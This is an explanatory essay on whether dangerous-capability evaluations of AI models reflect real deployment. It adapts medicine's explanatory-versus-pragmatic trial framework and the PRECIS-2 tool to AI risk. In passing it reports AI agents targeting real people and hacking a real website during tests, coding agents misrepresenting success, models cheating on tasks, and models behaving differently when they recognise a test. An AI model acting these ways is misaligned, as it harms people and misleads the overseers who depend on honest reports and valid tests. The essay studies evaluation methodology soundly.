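# Resolving disputes over whether dangerous-capability evaluations represent real deployment

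## What does it mean to say that a dangerous-capability evaluation is unrepresentative?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests usually cover cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reserves the word "dangerous" for a skill that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Explaining uranium enrichment well is not enough to meet that definition, because a would-be bomb-maker would still lack centrifuges and fissile material.

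Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models and publish the results in reports known as system cards or model cards. Governments test them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for risks in the most advanced models before those risks reach the public, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Nine countries and the European Union work on shared methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published *Best Practice* (2026). Independent evaluators include METR and Apollo Research, and the security firm Gray Swan publishes results for 78 model releases in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators'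 independence. Testing before release sometimes takes place under significant time constraints, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

People argue about whether dangerous-capability evaluations resemble real use because important decisions depend on them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says the results help decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety research should address. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to a limited release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the cost of the accompanying effort to secure critical software at more than $100 million.

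### The parts of a test

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's computers. Its staff build a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, with twenty machines and a protected file on the finance server. They tell the model to get the file, and it succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts.

That score reflects a whole setup, and the model is only one part of it. The institute tested a particular model variant, with its own training checkpoint (a saved state of the model at some point in training), fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), settings and safeguards. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the system's identity, such as its version and any fine-tuning, from its operating conditions, such as its tools, means of access and computing budget. A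 name like "Mythos" doesn't specify either the exact system or its operating conditions. For example, the institute may have received a checkpoint some weeks older than the one that goes on sale under the same name.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that a developer puts in place to prevent harmful use. In the example, the developer has switched off a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, because the developer learns little about whether a model can do a task if the model refuses it.

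The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. Without one, the model could only write text about the finance server. Engineers at Anthropic point out that evaluating an "agent", a model working through a task with a harness, means evaluating the harness and the model together.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to perform as well as it can, for example by rewriting instructions, adding tools or allowing more time. The Network adds that evaluators may aim for whatever level of performance their question concerns, which need not be the maximum.

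That level depends on the threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, with what skill and resources, and by what route. For the office network, it might be a criminal group with two competent programmers, a few thousand dollars for computing and a stolen staff password. CSIS argues that the same model can create very different levels of risk depending on whether the attacker is a novice or a state that already has most of what it needs. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that evaluators ask, among other things, whether access to the model raises a malicious actor's chance of success. A human uplift study addresses that question directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model.

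To call an evaluation unrepresentative is to say that it has too little external validity, which is the degree to which a result holds for people, settings and systems other than those tested. This criticism does not imply that the evaluators did poor work. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) compares AI evaluations to laboratory experiments, which can be sound and still fail to support a broader claim. In her example from biology, a model finds errors that someone has planted in a published laboratory protocol. This is not direct evidence that the model can help a user whose own experiment has failed, although the two skills may overlap.

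### Two opposite complaints

One complaint is that a reassuring result came from a test that was too weak. If the model in the example had never reached the file, a critic might answer that the institute gave it a crude scaffold and an hour of computing, and that a patient criminal would do better. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure does not establish an upper bound, because a better scaffold or further training might turn the failure into a success.

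For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR based its agreement on other grounds, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), made the broader charge that companies were "undereliciting and thus underestimating" what their models could do.

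The opposite complaint is that a test produced an alarming result because it was too permissive. The institute switched off the filter, and perhaps nobody was defending the simulated network, so 6 successes out of 10 may exaggerate the danger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a similar objection when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* (2026), he wrote that the system had "a much easier job than in real life", with a protective layer called sandboxing turned off. An OpenAI spokesperson likewise said that a test in which the company's models had broken into a real website involved "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

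Evaluators often choose permissive conditions on purpose. AISI gives models internet access and has developers' filters disabled to find the most a model can do. But after agents in one such test targeted real people in July 2026, AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

Changing an evaluation to answer the complaint that it understates risk can invite the complaint that it overstates risk, and vice versa. More computing power and better tools make a reassuring result harder to dismiss, but they also make the test less like what most users have. An institute that disables a model's filter and then supplies a crude scaffold can be accused of overstating the risk by removing the filter and understating it by using the scaffold. Advice to make a test more realistic is therefore of little use unless it specifies which users the test should represent.

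### Completing the complaint

The criticism that a dangerous-capability evaluation is "unrepresentative" is incomplete unless the critic names the deployment, the condition that differs between it and the evaluation, and the claim that the result is supposed to support.

Deployment means the real use of a model, and it takes several forms. AISI distinguishes use inside the companies that build models, use by trusted partners and use by the public. A fourth form is the release of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone can then download and run. Because the developer switched off the filter for the institute, the range differs from the public product, where the filter is on. In this respect, though, the range may match the situation of a security firm that the developer has exempted from the filter, or of the developer's own researchers. Once the weights are released,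 attackers can remove safeguards themselves, and Barnett and Thiergart note that this puts them in essentially the same position as the evaluators. In that case, a permissive test may be the realistic one.

The condition has to be specific enough to check. For example, the institute can confirm that nobody was watching the network for intruders, and can change that in another run. The objection that "a laboratory is not the real world" applies to every test, so it doesn't discredit any particular one. It also matters whether the condition makes the task easier or harder. Missing defenders make a break-in easier, which casts doubt on a success, while obsolete hacking tools make it harder, which casts doubt only on a failure. Some differences have no obvious direction, such as evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which might lead it to try harder, hold back or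 change nothing.

The claim is the part that disputants most often leave unstated, and the dispute over Mythos depended on it. In one test, Anthropic had its models try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The target was a component of Firefox running in a container, "without the browser's process sandbox and other defense-in-depth mitigations", according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. The sandbox is a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. The widely repeated success rates were 72% for Mythos and 1% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. *Against credulous AI hype* called this presentation of the result selective and misleading.

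Marcus's objection about the missing sandbox does little to weaken the claim that Mythos is far better than Opus 4.6 at this stage of an attack, provided that both models worked on the same reduced target. But it almost completely undermines the claim that a criminal with Mythos could take over the computer of anyone who uses Firefox, because the criminal would still have to get through the sandbox, and the test contains no evidence about that.

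OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) builds this dependence into its advice by matching the set-up to the kind of claim. It recommends the strongest credible scaffold and budget for claims about capability, a determined attack on the safeguards for claims about how well they hold, and fixed tasks and scoring for claims that compare models. By that standard, the institute's run on the office network supports no conclusion about whether the filter works, because the filter was off.

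Whether evidence is sufficient also depends on the conclusion it has to support. A company can reasonably take precautions on weaker evidence than it would need to announce that amateurs can now build a biological weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found no strong evidence in the existing tests that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but it judged Anthropic largely justified in adopting a stricter tier of precautions because the tests did make such a risk plausible.

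### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and how often harm follows

Claims about danger also differ in kind. "The model can take the file from the finance server" is a claim about capability, and one genuine success establishes it for that set-up. "The model, asked to fix a printer, will break into the finance server without being told to" is a claim about tendency, which researchers also call propensity. "Attackers will use this model to rob several companies a year" is a claim about how often harm will occur.

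Anthropic distinguishes a model's specific capabilities from its propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and says its safety evaluations measure the latter. Gray Swan also reports its measurements separately. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it reports a 5.7% chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse, and an 8.0% rate of cheating on ordinary tasks. Neither number measures how much the model knows about chemical weapons.

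A model's tendencies depend on its circumstances, which makes its behavior in real use hard to predict from a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations at OpenAI. All six behaved worse in the tests. Many people fear the reverse, that a model will behave well only while being tested, and the finding does not rule that out for other models or other tests. But it shows that a measured tendency can mislead in either direction.

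Frequency depends on much that no test of a model contains: how many people try, how many get past the safeguards, and how well the victims defend themselves. A rough sum for the office example, with invented numbers, is

expected break-ins = attackers × share who get past the safeguards × success rate against a defended network.

If 200 attackers make one attempt each, the safeguards let 5% of them through, and the model succeeds 30% of the time when someone is defending the network, there would be 3 break-ins (200 × 0.05 × 0.3). If the developer releases the weights and every attacker removes the safeguards, there would be 60 (200 × 1 × 0.3). The institute's figure of 6 in 10 came from an undefended network. It is the same in both cases, and neither calculation uses it directly.

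Researchers can sometimes measure how often a behaviour occurs in use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. The study counted bad behaviour rather than harm, and its sessions came from one public dataset and the traffic of Zhang's organisation, Transluce. Attacks on companies are harder to measure because they are much rarer than coding sessions and attackers do not share their records. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards agency NIST about monitoring AI systems after deployment, describe the field's best practices, validated methods and common terminology as nascent.

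People on both sides of a dispute confuse these kinds of claim. Alarmed readers infer that a model will do something because it can, while reassured readers infer that it cannot because it rarely has. Medical researchers have long dealt with a related difficulty by separating explanatory trials, run under ideal conditions, from pragmatic trials, run under usual ones. Every test of a model differs from every deployment in some respect, so pointing out a difference is not enough to overturn a result, and we need a way to tell which differences do.

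## How does medicine separate trials under ideal conditions from trials under usual care?

The French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch named the two kinds of trial in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (1967). They argued that most clinical trials were badly formulated because their designers had not decided which of two problems they were trying to solve. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment can work, usually through a proposed biological mechanism. A pragmatic trial helps doctors decide which treatment to choose in practice. In both kinds, researchers assign patients to treatments at random so that the groups are comparable, but most other design decisions depend on which problem the trial addresses.

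One example is a hypothetical drug that makes tumours more sensitive to radiotherapy. Patients take the drug for 30 days and then have radiotherapy, while a comparison group has radiotherapy alone. In the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, the trial researcher Merrick Zwarenstein explains that when the comparison group starts radiotherapy depends on the trial's purpose. In an explanatory trial, these patients also wait 30 days, so the drug is the only difference between the groups. In a pragmatic trial, they start immediately, because that is what their doctors would otherwise do.

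Investigators in the two kinds of trial can correctly reach different conclusions about the same drug. Suppose, for illustration, that five-year survival is 50% after immediate radiotherapy, 40% after radiotherapy that starts a month late, and 47% after the drug followed by the same late radiotherapy. Investigators in the explanatory trial compare 47% with 40% and conclude that the drug makes radiotherapy more effective. Investigators in the pragmatic trial compare 47% with 50% and conclude that doctors should not use this regimen. A critic would be right that the delay makes the explanatory trial unrepresentative, but wrong to infer that the drug does nothing.

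Researchers now use "efficacy" for the effect of a treatment under ideal conditions and "effectiveness" for its effect in normal practice. Treweek and Zwarenstein's *Making trials matter* (2009) associates efficacy with well-resourced settings, highly selected patients and close monitoring. The word "ideal" can mislead, because the month's delay in the radiotherapy example is meant to isolate the effect of the drug and is not ideal for any patient.

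### How the purpose shapes the design

Investigators who want to detect a mechanism often choose patients with severe disease, who have the most room to improve, and exclude those who are unlikely to take their medicine. They give the highest safe dose and measure short-term biological signs. Investigators who want to guide practice enroll nearly everyone who might receive the treatment, let doctors deliver it as they usually would, and count outcomes that matter to patients, such as death.

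The two purposes also call for different treatment of patients' beliefs. A placebo lets investigators separate a drug's biological action from the effect of expecting to get better. In a pragmatic trial, that expectation counts as part of the treatment because it is also present in practice. A similar disagreement arose in eighteenth-century Paris over "animal magnetism", a healing force that Franz Mesmer claimed to control. Mesmer proposed an open comparison between his patients and those of orthodox doctors, which could have shown whether people felt better after his treatment. A royal commission instead ran a blinded test of whether the force existed and found no evidence for it.

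Schwartz and Lellouch reasoned that when patients abandon a treatment, a pragmatic trial should still count them in their randomly assigned group, because patients abandon treatments in ordinary life too. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. In an explanatory trial, early withdrawal suggests that the patient was unsuited to the treatment, which is a reason to exclude that patient. Regulators came to require intention-to-treat analysis for both kinds of trial after a re-examination of a heart drug trial showed that its result was not statistically significant when the excluded patients were included.

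Even the statistical errors that matter are different. Investigators conventionally limit the chance of declaring a difference that does not exist, often to 5%, and the chance of missing a real one, often to 20%. But a doctor who must pick one of two equally safe and affordable treatments loses nothing by picking either when they work equally well. The only harmful error is to pick the worse one. The number of patients needed to deal with a given difference is proportional to

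- (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.8 in the conventional trial
- 1.64² ≈ 2.7 in a trial that only limits the chance of recommending the worse treatment to 5%.

Each figure in the sums is the number of standard errors that corresponds to an error rate. The second trial needs about a third as many patients. Zwarenstein notes that this idea has not caught on, perhaps because drug companies seeking approval want to show even small advantages over competing drugs or placebos.

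A trial under usual care can detect an effect when a more explanatory trial does not, as two trials from 1986 show. Both tested the same dose of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, after heart attacks. The ISAM trial enrolled about 1,700 patients at specialist hospitals, used placebo infusions, and excluded people over 75 and anyone who arrived more than six hours after the attack. The Italian GISSI trial enrolled 11,806 patients in over 90% of the country's coronary care units, accepted arrivals up to twelve hours after the attack, and otherwise left usual care unchanged. In GISSI, 10.7% of patients given the drug died within 21 days, against 13% of the others. ISAM found no statistically significant difference in deaths, but it had only a seventh as many patients, too few to show whether the drug worked worse in specialist hospitals. GISSI's simple procedures made its larger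 size possible.

### Scoring a design with PRECIS-2

Few trials are purely explanatory or purely pragmatic. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) therefore treats the distinction as a continuum, and a trial can be more pragmatic in some respects than in others. PRECIS stands for Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary. More than 80 trial researchers, clinicians and policymakers helped develop this second version.

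A team designing a trial with PRECIS-2 first decides whether it is asking "Can this intervention work under ideal conditions?" or "Does this intervention work under usual conditions?" The team then makes a choice in each of nine domains and scores it from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). If the team is unsure of a score, it leaves it blank and discusses it. It then plots the scores on a nine-spoke wheel and revises any choices that do not suit the trial's purpose.

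The University of Aberdeen's *PRECIS-2 toolkit* includes a 2013 trial by Little and colleagues as a worked example. The trial tested ibuprofen, paracetamol and steam for respiratory infections in patients from 25 British general practices.

| Domain | What the team compares with usual care | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The kinds of patients in the trial | 5 | The trial accepted people aged three or over with acute infections; most exclusions reflected medical risks |
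| Recruitment | The effort spent on finding patients | 5 | Patients had already come to a doctor or nurse with an infection |
| Setting | The places where the trial runs | 5 | Ordinary general practices, where such patients usually go |
| Organisation | Staff, expertise and resources | 3 | Patients received information sheets, and the trial needed extra staff to collect results |
| Flexibility of delivery | Freedom in how staff give the treatment | 5 | Staff had full flexibility |
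| Flexibility of adherence | Pressure on patients to follow the treatment | 5 | Patients could ignore the advice |
| Follow-up | How closely staff track patients | 2 | Staff telephoned patients and sent reminders; usual care has no follow-up |
| Primary outcome | How much the main result matters to patients | 5 | Patients or parents recorded the severity of symptoms on days two to four |
| Primary analysis | How much of the data the analysis includes | 5 | Intention to treat, whether or not patients complied |

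The low score for follow-up gives readers a specific concern to assess, such as whether telephone calls reminded people to take their painkillers. Other scores are open to argument. For example, the trial excluded some people, including people with depression or psychosis, because they would have found it hard to keep a diary. Loudon and colleagues list such exclusions among the choices that lower an eligibility score, so a stricter rater might have given a 4.

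There is no agreed total score. The nine scores here average 4.4, but the average does not show that the follow-up was unusual, and a trial with the same average could depart from practice in a completely different way. Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021) state in *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* that there are no objectively preferred scores, for single domains or for all of them together. In *Pragmatic Elements*, a guide from a US National Institutes of Health research programme, O'Brien and Weinfurt likewise advise investigators to choose the degree of pragmatism that best answers their question, since a pragmatic trial is not inherently better or worse than a traditional one.

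The scores also depend on where people will apply the results. Loudon and colleagues give the example of a trial in a country's most specialised intensive care units. Its setting is pragmatic if the results are meant for those units, but more explanatory if they are meant for all intensive care units. Scoring a setting as "realistic" therefore requires naming the setting of interest, and judging whether an AI evaluation is representative similarly requires naming a deployment.

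### Loose labels and disagreeing raters

"Pragmatic" has become an attractive label, and many trials that carry it do not fit it well. Saesen, Depreytere and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism*, scored 42 cancer trials labelled pragmatic. The median trial averaged 3.13 per domain, close to the middle of the scale, and the lowest averaged 1.57. Some trials had a single site or used placebos. Database indexers had tagged some of the trials as pragmatic, so investigators were not always responsible for the mismatch. These averages conceal differences between domains, but they are adequate for showing that the label is used loosely.

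Scoring finished trials raises a further difficulty, which is that reviewers disagree. Willis, Shiely and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective use of the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2 trial design tool*, had two pairs of trained reviewers score 30 published trials. They measured agreement with kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Within pairs, kappa was low in every domain, and the highest values were 0.33 for follow-up and 0.32 for analysis. Each pair also discussed its scores and settled on a consensus, but the two pairs' consensus scores agreed no better.

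Kappa can make agreement look worse than it is when most scores cluster at one end of the scale, and most of these trials were predominantly pragmatic. If two reviewers each gave 90% of trials a 5 and the rest a 4, they would agree on 82% by chance, so actual agreement on 88% would produce a kappa of only 0.33. This probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement, though. When Willis and colleagues counted scores within one point of each other as agreement, the rate rose above 70% in eight domains, but reviewers could still have differed by two points or more in nearly 30% of cases. Willis and colleagues suggest a three-point scale for reviews of finished trials.

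Earlier tests of the tool had gone better, and Norton and colleagues describe the agreement between raters as good. The difference may have arisen partly because raters in the original tests worked from full trial protocols. Published reports often omit details, and Saesen and colleagues could score only a minority of their trials in all nine domains.

Missing information cannot explain all the disagreement over scores, because investigators also disagree with their own earlier scores. Lipman, Loudon and colleagues (2017), in *Framing the conversation*, asked the leaders of five trials to score their trials at the planning stage and again about a year later, without seeing their first answers. Of the 45 scores, 24 changed, but only three of those changes reflected a change in the trial's design. Darker, Loudon and colleagues (2022), in *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design*,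 held a half-day workshop on a finished pilot trial of a stop-smoking programme in Ireland. The trial was supposed to be pragmatic, but the seven participants judged it more explanatory. Their scores for recruitment still ranged from 1 to 4 after they had explained their reasons to each other.

Defenders of PRECIS-2 can reply that exposing disagreement is part of its purpose. This defence is good for planning a trial but weak for judging a finished one. Loudon and colleagues advise teams to discuss further any domain in which their scores vary widely, and at the design stage teams can still change the trial. If two people give a completed trial a 2 and a 4 for follow-up, scoring it has not resolved their disagreement. They would make more progress by checking the underlying facts, such as how often staff telephoned patients.

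### Spironolactone

Doctors can harm patients by extending a trial's result to different conditions, as the history of spironolactone, a heart failure drug, illustrates. The drug's main danger is hyperkalaemia, an excess of potassium in the blood that can fatally disturb the heartbeat. The danger is greater when patients also take ACE inhibitors, a standard treatment for heart failure.

The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) gave spironolactone or a placebo to 1,663 patients with severe heart failure, most of whom took ACE inhibitors. *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (1999) reports that 46% of the placebo group died, compared with 35% of the spironolactone group. The investigators estimated that the drug reduced the risk of death by 30%, and they stopped the trial early. Serious hyperkalaemia was rare, and *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports it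 in 14 patients on the drug and 10 on the placebo.

Neither the patients in RALES nor their care was typical. According to Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*, a section of the drug's prescribing information, the trial excluded anyone who already had high potassium or whose blood contained more than 2.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. Staff tested patients' blood every four weeks for the first twelve weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and then every six months.

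Doctors quickly took up the drug. Juurlink and colleagues, in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), examined records of more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario, Canada. Among those on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure, the figures changed as follows between 1994 and 2001:

| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
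|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimated that Ontario had 560 more of these admissions and 73 more deaths in hospital in 2001 than earlier trends predicted. The province's figures also did not show the benefits that RALES had found, since neither deaths from all causes nor readmissions for heart failure fell significantly.

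*Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010) found a different pattern in records from Tayside, a Scottish region of about 400,000 patients. Among patients like those in the Ontario study, but without its age limit, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 in late 2001, far above Ontario's level. Yet severe hyperkalaemia in outpatient blood tests fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100. Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia stayed at two or three in the periods reported, although counts that small are weak evidence by themselves.

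Wei and colleagues attribute the result to careful monitoring, and their figures are consistent with this. Laboratories in Tayside recorded about five potassium tests per patient on spironolactone in the first half of 1999 and again in the second half of 2001, when twice as many people were taking it. That is at least as many as the RALES schedule required, although tests on hospital patients may account for a large share. Doctors also acted on the results, and 78% of patients who developed severe hyperkalaemia stopped taking the drug.

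The choice of patients also matters. Of the heart failure patients in Tayside who developed severe hyperkalaemia, 76% had a previous creatinine level above 220 μmol/L, almost exactly the cutoff for exclusion from RALES. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites an American study in which 31% of patients prescribed spironolactone had creatinine or potassium levels that would have excluded them from RALES.

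These findings do not prove that monitoring made the difference. Both regional studies were observational, Wei and colleagues did not adjust for other risk factors, and neither team measured monitoring in both places. But the Scottish data make it hard to blame greater use of the drug alone. The Ontario findings leave the main result of RALES intact for patients like those in the trial who have regular blood tests, but they undermine the inference that the drug would be equally safe for a wider group with less careful supervision.

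### "Against pragmatism"

*Against pragmatism* (Kent and Kitsios, 2009) disputes the view that trials should simply be as realistic as possible, arguing that a treatment has no "true" effect for any trial to measure. It compares a treatment's effect to the weight of a litre of water, which is about a kilogram on Earth but a little over a third of that on Mars. Pragmatic and explanatory trials likewise measure a treatment's effect under different circumstances.

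Kent and Kitsios also argue that the kind of trial affects what a failure means. If a treatment fails under usual conditions, the cause might be poor diagnosis, skipped doses or inexperienced staff, so the treatment might still work elsewhere. A failure under the most favourable conditions is much stronger evidence that the treatment has no value. They call such evidence "definitive", which is true only if the trial was large enough and the conditions really were the most favourable. The ISAM trial failed to show that streptokinase saved lives in specialist hospitals, but the GISSI trial showed that it did in ordinary ones. The same caution applies when an AI model fails a test.

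A successful trial under usual care can also mislead, because a broad trial may include many people who gain nothing. Kent and Kitsios describe an 85-year-old woman with mild diabetes and heart failure who already takes five medicines. They would not give her another diabetes drug just because she met the entry criteria of a successful pragmatic trial, since her possible benefit is too small to justify the risk. They also worry that testing treatments only under usual care makes usual care the standard to aim for. A pragmatic trial of spironolactone in a region with poor monitoring might lead doctors to abandon the drug, when it would be better to test patients' blood more often.

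Supporters of pragmatic trials accept much of this. Zwarenstein writes that "there are many real worlds" and that applying a trial to any one of them takes judgement. Norton and colleagues say that a pragmatic trial needs to apply only to the patients and clinics for which its results are intended. On that view, doctors can take reassurance from the Scottish findings mainly if their patients have regular blood tests.

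## How far does the medical framework carry over to AI risk?

Researchers have already borrowed from clinical trials to evaluate AI, but mostly for purposes other than assessing dangerous capabilities. Jin, Noseworthy and Yao, in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence Solution Effectiveness*, give pragmatic trials a key role in showing whether medical AI products improve patients' health in routine practice. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes evaluating language models for health care in stages that mimic the phases of drug trials. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, look to medicine and education for ways to check whether ethics checklists and similar tools change how developers build AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026)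 comes closest to addressing dangerous capabilities. Its 33 guidelines cover randomised trials of what people can do with AI and draw partly on standards for planning and reporting clinical trials.

Nobody appears to have applied PRECIS-2 to dangerous-capability evaluations before, so the table below is a new, unvalidated proposal. Norton and colleagues have already adapted the tool for trials that try to change how health professionals work, revising the name, question or description of every domain. They also note that raters should leave adherence blank for some trials, such as trials of surgery, because patients who have consented to an operation have no further chance to skip the treatment. Some domains likewise have no counterpart when a model works alone.

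The examples in the table come from the institute that tested whether a model could take a file from an office network. In these examples, the deployment of interest is a product open to the public.

| PRECIS-2 domain | AI counterpart | Explanatory choice | Pragmatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The actors whom the test represents | Experts at getting results from a model | The mix of people who would attempt such a theft |
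| Recruitment | How evaluators find human participants; none if the model works alone | Paid specialists | No full equivalent, because real attackers will not volunteer |
| Setting | The environment | A network with known flaws and no defenders | Networks like those of likely victims, with staff watching for intruders |
| Organisation | Expertise and support around the model | Engineers who diagnose failures and improve the instructions | Only the help that attackers could get |
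| Flexibility of delivery | The scaffold and computing budget | The best tools and a large budget | The tools and budgets that attackers have |
| Flexibility of adherence | Pressure on participants to use the model; none if the model works alone | Training and reminders | Participants may ignore the model |
| Follow-up | Monitoring of attempts (a loose match) | Evaluators record everything and never step in | The developer looks for misuse and may suspend accounts |
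| Primary outcome | What counts as success | A working attack on one program | Theft of the file from a defended network |
| Primary analysis | Which attempts count | Only attempts without refusals or crashes | Every attempt |

The choice of analysis can change a result considerably. Suppose two of the institute's ten attempts ended in refusals. Counting every attempt gives a success rate of 6 in 10, while leaving out the refusals gives 6 in 8. The higher figure is a better estimate of what the model can do when it does not refuse.

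Delivery carries over less well. In a drug trial, a strict protocol usually gives the treatment its best chance of working, but an AI agent may do better when it is free to change tactics. Follow-up differs too. Telephoning patients can change their behaviour, whereas recording a model's actions affects the outcome only if someone steps in or the model recognises a test and behaves differently.

PRECIS-2 also has no domain for differences between the tested and released product. Drug trials don't need one, because they normally test the same pill that pharmacies sell. But the released version of an AI model may differ from the tested one, so an AI version of the tool needs a tenth domain for the model variant.

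### The missing comparison group

Loudon and colleagues designed PRECIS-2 for trials with two groups, one of which receives usual care. Many dangerous-capability evaluations, including the institute's, have only one group. The institute therefore learned how often its model succeeds, but not how much the model adds. If the same criminals would get the file in 5 attempts out of 10 without the model, it adds little.

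Human uplift studies do have a comparison group, but "usual care" is hard to define when people already use AI every day. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such studies. Some of these studies allowed the comparison group only basic internet search, while others provided human experts or alternative software. The same model could look very helpful or nearly useless depending on what the comparison group was given.

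Keeping the groups separate is also difficult. Patients in a drug trial's comparison group usually cannot get the drug, as one interviewee observed, but participants in an uplift study can easily open a chatbot. Researchers also cannot use a placebo to disguise the treatment, because people know when they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how well they do. Paskov and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide whether to treat those expectations as a distortion or as part of realistic use. Mesmer's proposed trial and the royal commission's differed on the same choice.

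These matches are loose, and Willis and colleagues found poor agreement among people scoring finished medical trials, so the table is more useful as a list of differences to check than as a scorecard.

### Conditions that favour harm

"Ideal conditions" have opposite implications for safety in the two fields. In a drug trial, they favour finding a benefit, and they can hide harms if investigators exclude frail patients. *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events* compared hundreds of drug trials with the health records of 2.3 million people in Wales. For 12 of 21 medical conditions, trial participants had fewer serious adverse events than the researchers expected from the rates among patients in routine care, after allowing for age and sex. These events include hospital admissions and deaths from any cause, so the most likely explanation is that the trials enrolled healthier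 people than doctors usually treat.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, ideal conditions make the harmful act more likely, so a permissive test like the institute's may overstate the harm from ordinary use. Someone who has learned from medicine that ideal conditions conceal danger would expect the test to understate that harm.

The medical pattern does apply to tests of safeguards. If evaluators try a filter only on direct requests for help with hacking, the conditions favour the filter, and it may look much more effective than it will be against people who disguise their requests. It is therefore useful to establish which outcome any test's conditions favour.

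### Success as a function of the set-up

A little notation makes the two kinds of evaluation easier to compare. Let S(v, f, e, a) be the chance that one attempt at a harmful task succeeds when actor a uses model variant v with scaffold f in environment e. The scaffold here includes the computing budget for the attempt. Let w(v, f, e, a) be the share of all real attempts that use that set-up, so that the shares add up to 1. Then:

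- explanatory value = the highest S(v, f, e, a) among all set-ups within a stated budget
- pragmatic value = the sum, over all set-ups, of w(v, f, e, a) × S(v, f, e, a)

The explanatory value is a maximum and the pragmatic value is an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use the public product to attack defended offices in three ways:

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of success |
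|---|---|---|
| Novices whom the filter stops | 90% | 0% |
| Novices who get past the filter | 9% | 2% |
| Skilled criminals with a good scaffold who get past the filter | 1% | 40% |

The pragmatic value is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0058, or about 0.6%. The institute's test on an undefended network gave 60%. A company that quotes the lower figure and a critic who quotes the higher one could both be right, because the two figures measure different things.

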